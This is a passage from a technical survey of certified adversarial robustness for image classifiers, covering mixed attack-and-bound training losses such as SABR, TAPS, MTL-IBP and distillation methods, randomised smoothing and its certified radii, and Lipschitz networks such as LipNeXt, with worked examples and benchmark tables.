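An attack loss has the opposite fault of doing too little to make the network certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to find that 65.5% of neurons might be unstable in a PGD-trained network, compared with 1.2% in an IBP-trained one. Loose intervals inflate the first figure, but a certifier that starts from such bounds still has far more cases to examine in the PGD-trained network.

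Better certifiers made a compromise between attacks and bounds possible in training. An IBP-trained network has to be simple enough for intervals to certify, whereas branch and bound can handle a moderate number of unstable neurons. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) say in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that these stronger certifiers motivated the mixed methods. COLT, an early mixed method, combined attacks with the DeepZ relaxation. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than IBP's at 2/255 (60.5% against 52.9%) but lower at 8/255 (27.5% against 35.0%).

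Giving up the upper bound in training does not weaken the certificates, because the certifier still runs separately on the finished network. Papers often call mixed methods unsound, but only their training loss is unsound. However, developers can no longer treat a loss below ln 2 on a training image as a certificate for that image, as they can with a certified loss.

### SABR

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, applies intervals to a small part of the allowed region. For a training image x and radius ε, it works as follows:

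1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Set a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attacked point just far enough towards x that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the allowed region.
4. Compute interval bounds for that box and train on their cross-entropy loss.

For a pixel value of 0.50, a radius of 0.10 and λ = 0.2, τ is 0.02. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.60, SABR moves the centre of the box back to 0.58. The box then covers 0.56 to 0.60 instead of 0.40 to 0.60.

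Network A, whose margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, shows how the size of the box affects the bound. Suppose the attack finds x = 1. With λ = 0.2 the box runs from 0.6 to 1, where ReLU(−x) is 0, so intervals give the true smallest margin of 0.5. With λ = 0.6 the box runs from −0.2 to 1 and the bound is 0.3. With λ = 1 the bound is the ordinary IBP bound of −0.5. In a real network, SABR's loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst point, or higher if the intervals are still loose.

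Shrinking the box narrows the output intervals more than proportionally, because most neurons in a trained network are off for a typical image. If a neuron's input interval is centred on −1, its output is always 0 when the half-width is 0.5, but ranges from 0 to 1 when the half-width is 2. Müller and colleagues proved that when inputs to a ReLU are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows faster than in proportion to the input width.

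On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. The IBP results came from an earlier paper, but SABR was still clearly ahead when *CTBENCH* tested both methods with the same certifier. At 8/255, SABR improved on IBP's clean accuracy, from 48.94% to 52.38%, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.13%. In the SABR network at 2/255, 3.7% of neurons were unstable, about three times as many as in the IBP network but still few enough for MN-BaB to handle.

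### TAPS and STAPS

TAPS divides the network instead of shrinking the region. It uses intervals to pass the full region through the first layers, which gives a box of possible values at the dividing point, and then runs PGD inside that box on the remaining layers. Intervals make the box too large, while PGD may miss the worst point inside it. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) chose this combination in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* because these two errors partly cancel.

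Suppose the first layers output two values, h₁ and h₂, each with an interval from 0 to 1, and the remaining layers compute the margin

1.5 − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

Propagating intervals through the whole network gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. An attack inside the box can find the smallest margin there, 0.5, at h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. If the first layers never output those two values together, even 0.5 is lower than the true smallest margin.

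TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because each class's margin may be smallest at a different point. It puts the resulting margins into the cross-entropy loss in place of certified bounds.

Training the first layers requires a further step, because the attacked point comes from a search and has no well-defined derivative with respect to the ends of the box. Mao and colleagues use a substitute that they call a gradient connector. If one value v of the attacked point lies in an interval from l to u, they set

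∂v/∂l = max(0, 1 − 2(v − l)/(u − l))

and treat the upper end symmetrically. For an interval from 0 to 1 and v = 0.1, the lower end gets a weight of 0.8 and the upper end gets none. A simpler rule that counted only values exactly at an end would give many neurons no gradient at all.

The full training loss is the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss. By the product rule, its gradient is

L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP

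An image that intervals are far from certifying has a large IBP loss, so training on it gives more weight to the TAPS gradient.

STAPS works like TAPS but starts from SABR's small box instead of the full region. TAPS and STAPS both need a lot of computation because they attack every wrong class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives formulas for the computation used in training. Under its formulas, with ten classes, eight attack steps and half the network's computation after the dividing point, a TAPS training step takes about 46 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a SABR step takes about 10 times as much.

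The extra computation improves the estimate of the worst-case loss. On a small three-layer network, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

### Expressive losses and MTL-IBP

Much simpler mixtures turned out to work about as well. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a single number α, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN, moves it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. The loss must equal the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and it must rise with α in between. SABR meets this definition, with λ in the role of α. De Palma and colleagues added three losses that need only an attack and one set of interval bounds:

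- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP
- CC-IBP averages the margins under attack and their interval bounds, (1 − α)·m_attack + α·z_IBP, and then computes the cross-entropy.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

In the cat picture example from the account of certified losses, the margins over "dog" and "truck" were 0.4 and 3.6 under attack, and their lower bounds were −0.5 and 2.0. If the bounds come from intervals, the attack loss is 0.529 and the IBP loss is 1.024. At α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.529 + 0.1 × 1.024 = 0.579.

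| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.534 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 1.024 | 1.024 | 1.024 |

At α = 0.1, all three losses are below ln 2 although the bound for "dog" is negative and the image has no certificate.

The choice of α matters more than this table suggests, because a network trained mostly on attacks usually has much looser intervals. Suppose the bounds were −60 for "dog" and −55 for "truck", so that the IBP loss was 60.0. At α = 0.004, the MTL-IBP loss would be

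0.996 × 0.529 + 0.004 × 60.0 = 0.77

A term with a weight of 0.4% (α = 0.004) would then make up almost a third of the loss. CC-IBP would give a similar loss of 0.82 at α = 0.01, and Exp-IBP would give 0.83 at α = 0.095. De Palma and colleagues used these three values of α for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For 8/255, they set α to 0.5 for all three methods.

At 2/255, they also ran the attack at a radius of 4.2/255 while computing the intervals at 2/255. This gives the attack more influence, but the attack loss is then no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss at 2/255.

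De Palma and colleagues note that Fan and Li had already used a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP's in 2021, with α fixed at 0.5, as a baseline in a slower layer-by-layer procedure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 26.22% of the images for that baseline and 34.61% for MTL-IBP at the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the training procedure, including the starting weights and penalty of Shi and colleagues.

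Careful tuning also explains much of the progress on Tiny ImageNet. MTL-IBP reached 26.09% certified accuracy at 1/255, compared with 22.16% for STAPS, the best earlier result. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR, it performed about as well as their own methods. They conclude that being able to adjust the balance between attacks and bounds matters more than the exact formula.

They also questioned SABR and TAPS's aim of estimating the worst-case loss as accurately as possible. They trained networks with SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP at several values of α and compared each training loss with a bound computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class. The best network, judged by the sum of its clean loss and this bound, was often not the one with the most accurate training loss. The better networks came from training losses above the branch-and-bound value at 2/255 and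 below it at 8/255. These comparisons used only 100 validation images, but they are a reason not to judge a training loss by its accuracy alone.

### CC-DIST and AD-CERT

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher has already gone through adversarial training and is accurate but hard to certify. In both methods, teacher and student have the same architecture, CNN7.

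CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that trains the student to match the teacher's features, the neuron values just before the last layer. For each feature, it takes a weighted average of the student's value under attack and each end of the student's interval, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther of the two averages.

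For example, suppose the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 0.8 and the student's interval runs from 0 to 3. At α = 0.01, the two averages are 0.792 and 0.822, so the penalty is 0.208², or 0.043. At α = 0.5, they are 0.4 and 1.9, so the penalty is 0.9², or 0.81. With a small α, the student therefore mostly learns to match the teacher's features under attack, and raising α pushes it to narrow its intervals around those features.

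The next table compares CC-DIST with CC-IBP alone, averaged over six training runs.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP: clean | CC-IBP: certified | CC-DIST: clean | CC-DIST: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

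The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is well within the variation between runs, but the other three gains are larger than that variation. The student is certifiable because of the interval terms, not the teacher. At 2/255, the certifier proved one student robust on 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and its teacher on 1.2%.

AD-CERT, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced in June 2026, makes the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its loss is

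(1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP

Here x_adv is an attacked image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The KL term trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The interval term does not use the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives the clean cat picture probabilities of 80% for cat, 18% for dog and 2% for truck. Under attack, the student's margins for "cat" are 0.4 over "dog" and 3.6 over "truck". These correspond to probabilities of 59%, 39% and 2%, and the divergence is 0.108. The divergence reaches zero when the margins are ln(0.80/0.18) ≈ 1.49 and ln(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.69. Ordinary adversarial training has no finite target like this, because its loss keeps falling as the margins grow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial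 Distillation* suggests that a finite target makes the loss smoother, but its experiments do not test this explanation separately.

The divergence is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss. However, the divergence has the same gradient as the loss in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, this is 0.59 − 0.80 = −0.21 for "cat", so training raises that logit.

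In one experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%. CC-IBP without any teacher reached 34.80%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from using probabilities as labels, whether or not the teacher is robust.

### AD-CERT's scores

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for AD-CERT and its nearest rivals. The TAPS/STAPS row shows whichever of the two had the higher certified accuracy.

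| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| TAPS/STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
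| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in each column, but it leads CC-DIST by at most half a percentage point, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy in every column. At 8/255, plain IBP is within 0.6 points of AD-CERT's certified accuracy. SortNet, which uses a different architecture, does better than all of them at that radius, with 40.39%. On MNIST, AD-CERT's lead is one image in 10,000 at radius 0.1 and three at radius 0.3. The results also come from different certifiers and time limits, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that comparing a single configuration of each method can mislead.

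A controlled comparison used the same teachers, training code and certifier for both distillation methods.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
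| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

On average, CC-DIST's clean accuracy was 1.69 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy was 3.52 points lower. The difference in certified accuracy does not show that AD-CERT's networks are more robust, because the two methods' intervals between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap in all three settings.

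The comparison also used settings chosen for AD-CERT. With its own teacher and training code, CC-DIST had reached 64.60% at 2/255, almost five points more than in this comparison. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* names the teacher as the main remaining difference and suggests that CC-DIST's loss may regularise the network more strongly. But at the two smaller radii, CC-DIST had higher accuracy both on clean images and under attack, which weaker regularisation usually produces. A larger α might have recovered some of CC-DIST's lost certificates, but the comparison used the same α for both methods.

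Over three training runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 35.05% and CC-DIST 34.68%. AD-CERT's results varied the least.

### How α changes the network

The same paper reports results for AD-CERT trained on Tiny ImageNet with eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, accuracy on clean images and under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply. SABR follows the same pattern on CIFAR-10 as λ falls.

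As α falls, certified accuracy rises at first because a network with looser intervals classifies more images correctly and robustly, and branch and bound can still prove robustness for most of them. As α falls further, more neurons become unstable, until the certifier runs out of time. Certified accuracy can therefore collapse without the network becoming easier to attack.

The position of the peak depends on the certifier. Müller and colleagues tested their SABR networks with intervals, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the three certified nearly the same share of images. As λ fell, the share certified by intervals dropped quickly and DeepPoly's dropped more slowly, while MN-BaB's rose before it fell. Someone who must certify inputs quickly with intervals should therefore train with a larger λ or α than someone who can wait for branch and bound.

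The best α also depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance between clean and certified accuracy at α around 0.5 for a radius of 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. They explain that branch and bound is less effective at larger radii, so certifiability depends more on training. At 8/255, MTL-IBP still puts about half its weight on the IBP loss, which helps explain why mixed losses improve so little on IBP there.

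## Classifiers built so that certificates come cheaply

Networks trained on mixed losses still need branch and bound for many of their certificates, which can take minutes per image. Some researchers instead design the classifier so that a short formula certifies each answer. In randomised smoothing, the classifier returns the most common prediction over noisy copies of the input, and a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. This works with a network of any size and design, but each certificate takes thousands of runs. In a Lipschitz network, every layer limits how fast the logits can change, so the margin between the top two logits is enough to calculate the radius. This takes only one run, but the layers are tightly restricted.

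### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the ordinary network that labels the noisy copies, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + e) = c is highest

The noise e adds to every pixel value an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer after every change whose L2 size is below

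R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Earlier work also certified smoothed classifiers, but with smaller radii.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the two probabilities. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ, so that the noisy copies now scatter around x + δ. The certifier knows only that f chooses class A for a share p_A of the copies around x. A becomes rarest after the shift if f chooses it at the points that are likeliest around x compared with x + δ. For normal noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier, which answers A on one side of a plane at right angles to δ. The plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x to give A the right probability before the shift. After the shift, the probability of A is

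Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A remains more probable than the runner-up as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. After a shift of 0.5, class A still has a probability of at least Φ(2.326 − 1), or 91%. Its probability could fall to 50% only if the shift reached 1.16. An L2 change of size 1 can move one pixel value across its full range, or move 1,000 pixel values by about 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale.

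The two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the linear classifier in the proof is consistent with them and changes its answer just beyond R. A real network need not be this worst case, so g may be robust well beyond its certified radius. Unstable neurons don't matter here because the proof doesn't depend on the layers of f.

### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier runs f on N noisy copies of the input, counts how often f returns A, and derives a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability 1 − α. Researchers usually set α to 0.001. If f returns A on 9,900 of 10,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.9865, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.11 instead of the 1.16 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.99.

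Researchers also commonly replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version certifies nothing when p_A is at most one half. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the two-class formula would still give a radius of 0.18.

The number of copies sampled, N, limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. The lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/N), so the maximum radius grows slowly with N, from about 1.5σ for 100 copies to 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000.

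*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 10,000 noisy copies on one graphics card. At that speed, the 10,000 test images would take 39 hours. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that most smoothing experiments have therefore used at most 1,000 test images. It also describes even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate (α = 0.001) as too high where security is critical. At that α, 10,000 certificates could include up to ten false ones on average. A smaller α lowers that number but requires more copies for the same radius.

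Attempts to avoid sampling tend to lose the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the radius, and its predictions were too large on 19% to 23% of test inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of L1 size 3 (the sum of all pixel changes). That figure describes the approximation, and the network may behave differently, so it is not comparable with the 29.2% listed for the best sampled method.

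### Choosing the noise level

Stronger noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognise. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the dual-smoothing experiments, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. The last column is for a system that chooses the noise level σ separately for each image.

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ chosen per image |
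|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61% | 73.49% | 47.98% | 70.53% |
| 0.5 | 57.02% | 49.46% | 32.17% | 45.27% |
| 0.75 | 35.30% | 38.20% | 25.16% | 34.15% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.54% | 14.49% | 17.84% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.32% | 8.83% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

If the noise level σ is chosen separately for each image, that choice needs its own certificate, because an attacker could otherwise change the image so that the system picks a different σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev proved that the usual radius remains valid as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Each certificate may fail with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. Certifying an image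 this way takes 60% longer.

The per-image system beats a fixed σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table. A fixed σ = 0.5 does better than the per-image system up to a radius of 1.25, even though the group fine-tuned the classifier only for the per-image system. The benefit of the per-image system is that it covers a wider range of radii with one system.

Strong noise can also erase a class. Suppose the input is a single number, and f returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 and σ = 0.5, 95% of noisy copies fall inside the interval. At σ = 1.5 only 49.5% do, and the share is lower for every other x, so the smoothed classifier never returns A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses how smoothing shrinks decision regions and finds that, for a class confined to a bounded region, the largest certifiable radius falls as the number of dimensions grows.

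### Training for smoothing

A base classifier trained without noisy images does badly in the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports an L1 comparison on CIFAR-10 in which certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 10.6% for a network with ordinary training, about as good as guessing, and 55.7% for one trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained on images with the same kind of noise that the certifier adds. Later methods also attacked the noisy images during training, or penalised the classifier for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same image.

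Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier as it is and puts a denoiser in front of it. The two together form the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. The best denoisers are diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. For smoothing, a single step is usually enough. On ImageNet, a 552-million-parameter diffusion model followed by a 305-million-parameter classifier reached 52.4% certified accuracy at L2 radius 1, compared with 37% for the best network of Cohen and colleagues.

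Denoised images still differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoising errors that mislead it most. On MNIST at radius 1.25, this raised certified accuracy to 92.0%, 2.2 percentage points above the best earlier method listed in the paper. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses more denoising steps. These add their own randomness, which the method reduces by voting over several denoised versions. Its ImageNet tests used only 250 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

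### The average certified radius

Many researchers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), which counts a misclassified image as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough samples. Its top class has probability exactly 1 under noise, so its certified radius on the images it gets right keeps growing with the number of samples, N.

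One comparison was between a constant classifier and a classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every image. It used two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant answer | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and above 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, although it misclassifies half the images.

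The score also gives more weight to improvements on images that are already easy. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Improvements that leave p_A below 0.5 add nothing.

This has affected how researchers train networks. In the group's survey, ten papers customised a model and claimed a record, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the highest ACR had lower accuracy on hard images than plain training with noise. The group then deliberately raised ACR to the highest value yet on CIFAR-10 by dropping hard images from training, showing easy ones more often and choosing the most harmful noise for them. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A instead of ACR. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as in the table of noise levels, also avoids relying on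 a single average.

### Why smoothing is weak against L∞ changes

Normal noise gives L2 certificates, whereas most work on certified training uses L∞. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived an L∞ radius for uniform noise, which spreads each pixel value evenly between γ below and γ above its original value. The noisy copies then fill a box with sides of length 2γ. If an attacker moves every pixel by r, the old and new boxes share a fraction (1 − r/2γ)^d of their volume, where d is the number of pixel values. In the worst case, f answers A everywhere in the part that the new box loses. A keeps its majority only if

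p_A − [1 − (1 − r/2γ)^d] > 1/2

which gives the radius 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d)).

With γ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.49 for a single pixel value but only 0.00022, or about one eighteenth of a step of 1/255, for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Normal noise does better. A change of size r in every pixel value has L2 size r√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius of 1.16 from the worked example gives an L∞ radius of 5.3/255. For an image of 224×224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528 and the L∞ radius falls to 0.76/255.

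Other noise distributions cannot remove this dependence on d. Several groups proved that smoothing cannot reach useful certified accuracy at L∞ radii above the order of 1/√d (reviewed in Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*). Higher image resolution reduces the effect somewhat because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ.

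### Lipschitz certificates

Smoothing also limits how fast a classifier's output can change with its input. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, and Brau and colleagues use this to derive the smoothing radius in two lines. But the smoothed classifier g has no formula that a computer can evaluate in one run. Lipschitz networks instead build the limit into their layers.

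Let F(x) be the list of logits, and let L be a constant such that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

Here L limits the whole list of logits, not a single margin. If a change δ moves the top logit by a and another logit by b, their margin changes by a − b. Since a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖², the margin can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖, which happens when the top logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. The answer therefore stays the same for every change of L2 size below

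margin / (√2·L)

In the cat picture with logits 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3, the margin is 1.5. If L = 1, the certified radius is 1.5/1.414, or about 1.06. At that distance, the "cat" logit could have fallen by 0.75 and the "dog" logit risen by 0.75.

A large margin does not guarantee much robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, yet changing the image by about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

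### Orthogonal layers

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. This bound can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the radius certified using the product is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

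Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so for any two inputs x and y

‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

Such a layer preserves every distance, as a rotation does, and so does any sequence of such layers.

The matrices have to stay orthogonal as training changes them. One option is to penalise the difference between WᵀW and I, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Another option is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and apply a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which for 2×2 matrices always gives a rotation. Another is the Cayley transform, which uses a matrix inverse, though Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that it cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. A third option is to change the optimiser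 so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The layers between the matrices matter too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but sends all negative values to zero, which erases the differences between them. Many Lipschitz networks therefore sort neighbouring values in pairs instead. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

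### Losses that reward large margins

With L fixed at 1, a network cannot raise its certified radius by multiplying all its logits. The training loss has to push for larger margins directly. An image is certified at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2·ε, which suggests the hinge loss

max(0, √2·ε − margin)

For the cat picture and ε = 1, the required margin is 1.414, so the hinge loss is already zero and the image has no effect on training. A smoother loss subtracts 1.414 from the correct logit before computing cross-entropy. This raises the loss on the cat picture from 0.21 to 0.68, so training continues to widen the margin. Dividing the logits by a higher temperature before the cross-entropy favours large radii even more, but lowers clean accuracy more.

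*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* builds the required margin into the classifier by adding an output for inputs that can't be certified. A more recent loss function gives less weight to images whose margins are already far above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other images.

### LipNeXt

Orthogonal layers were slow to train, and making Lipschitz networks larger had helped little. One earlier network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of Tiny ImageNet images at L2 radius 36/255, while much smaller ones did better. Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt, published in January 2026, to solve both problems.

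Its optimiser searches directly over orthogonal matrices. An exact step requires a matrix exponential, but steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. The errors accumulate, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. The group proved that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix, followed by an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without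 the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Each row gives results for networks trained for that radius.

| Network | Parameters | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
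| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt's gain of 8.2 percentage points at radius 1 is over a single earlier network about 40 times smaller, so some or all of it may come from size rather than design. At 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with extra images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet provides better evidence for the design, because a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of images there at 36/255, far more than the earlier network with 1.1 billion parameters.

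LipNeXt does improve with size. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks brought no gain.

The certificates assume that L is exactly 1. LipNeXt is trained in a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole program. A 32-block network multiplies by 96 orthogonal matrices. If each matrix stretched distances by 0.1%, L could reach 1.10, and the stated radii could be 10% too large.

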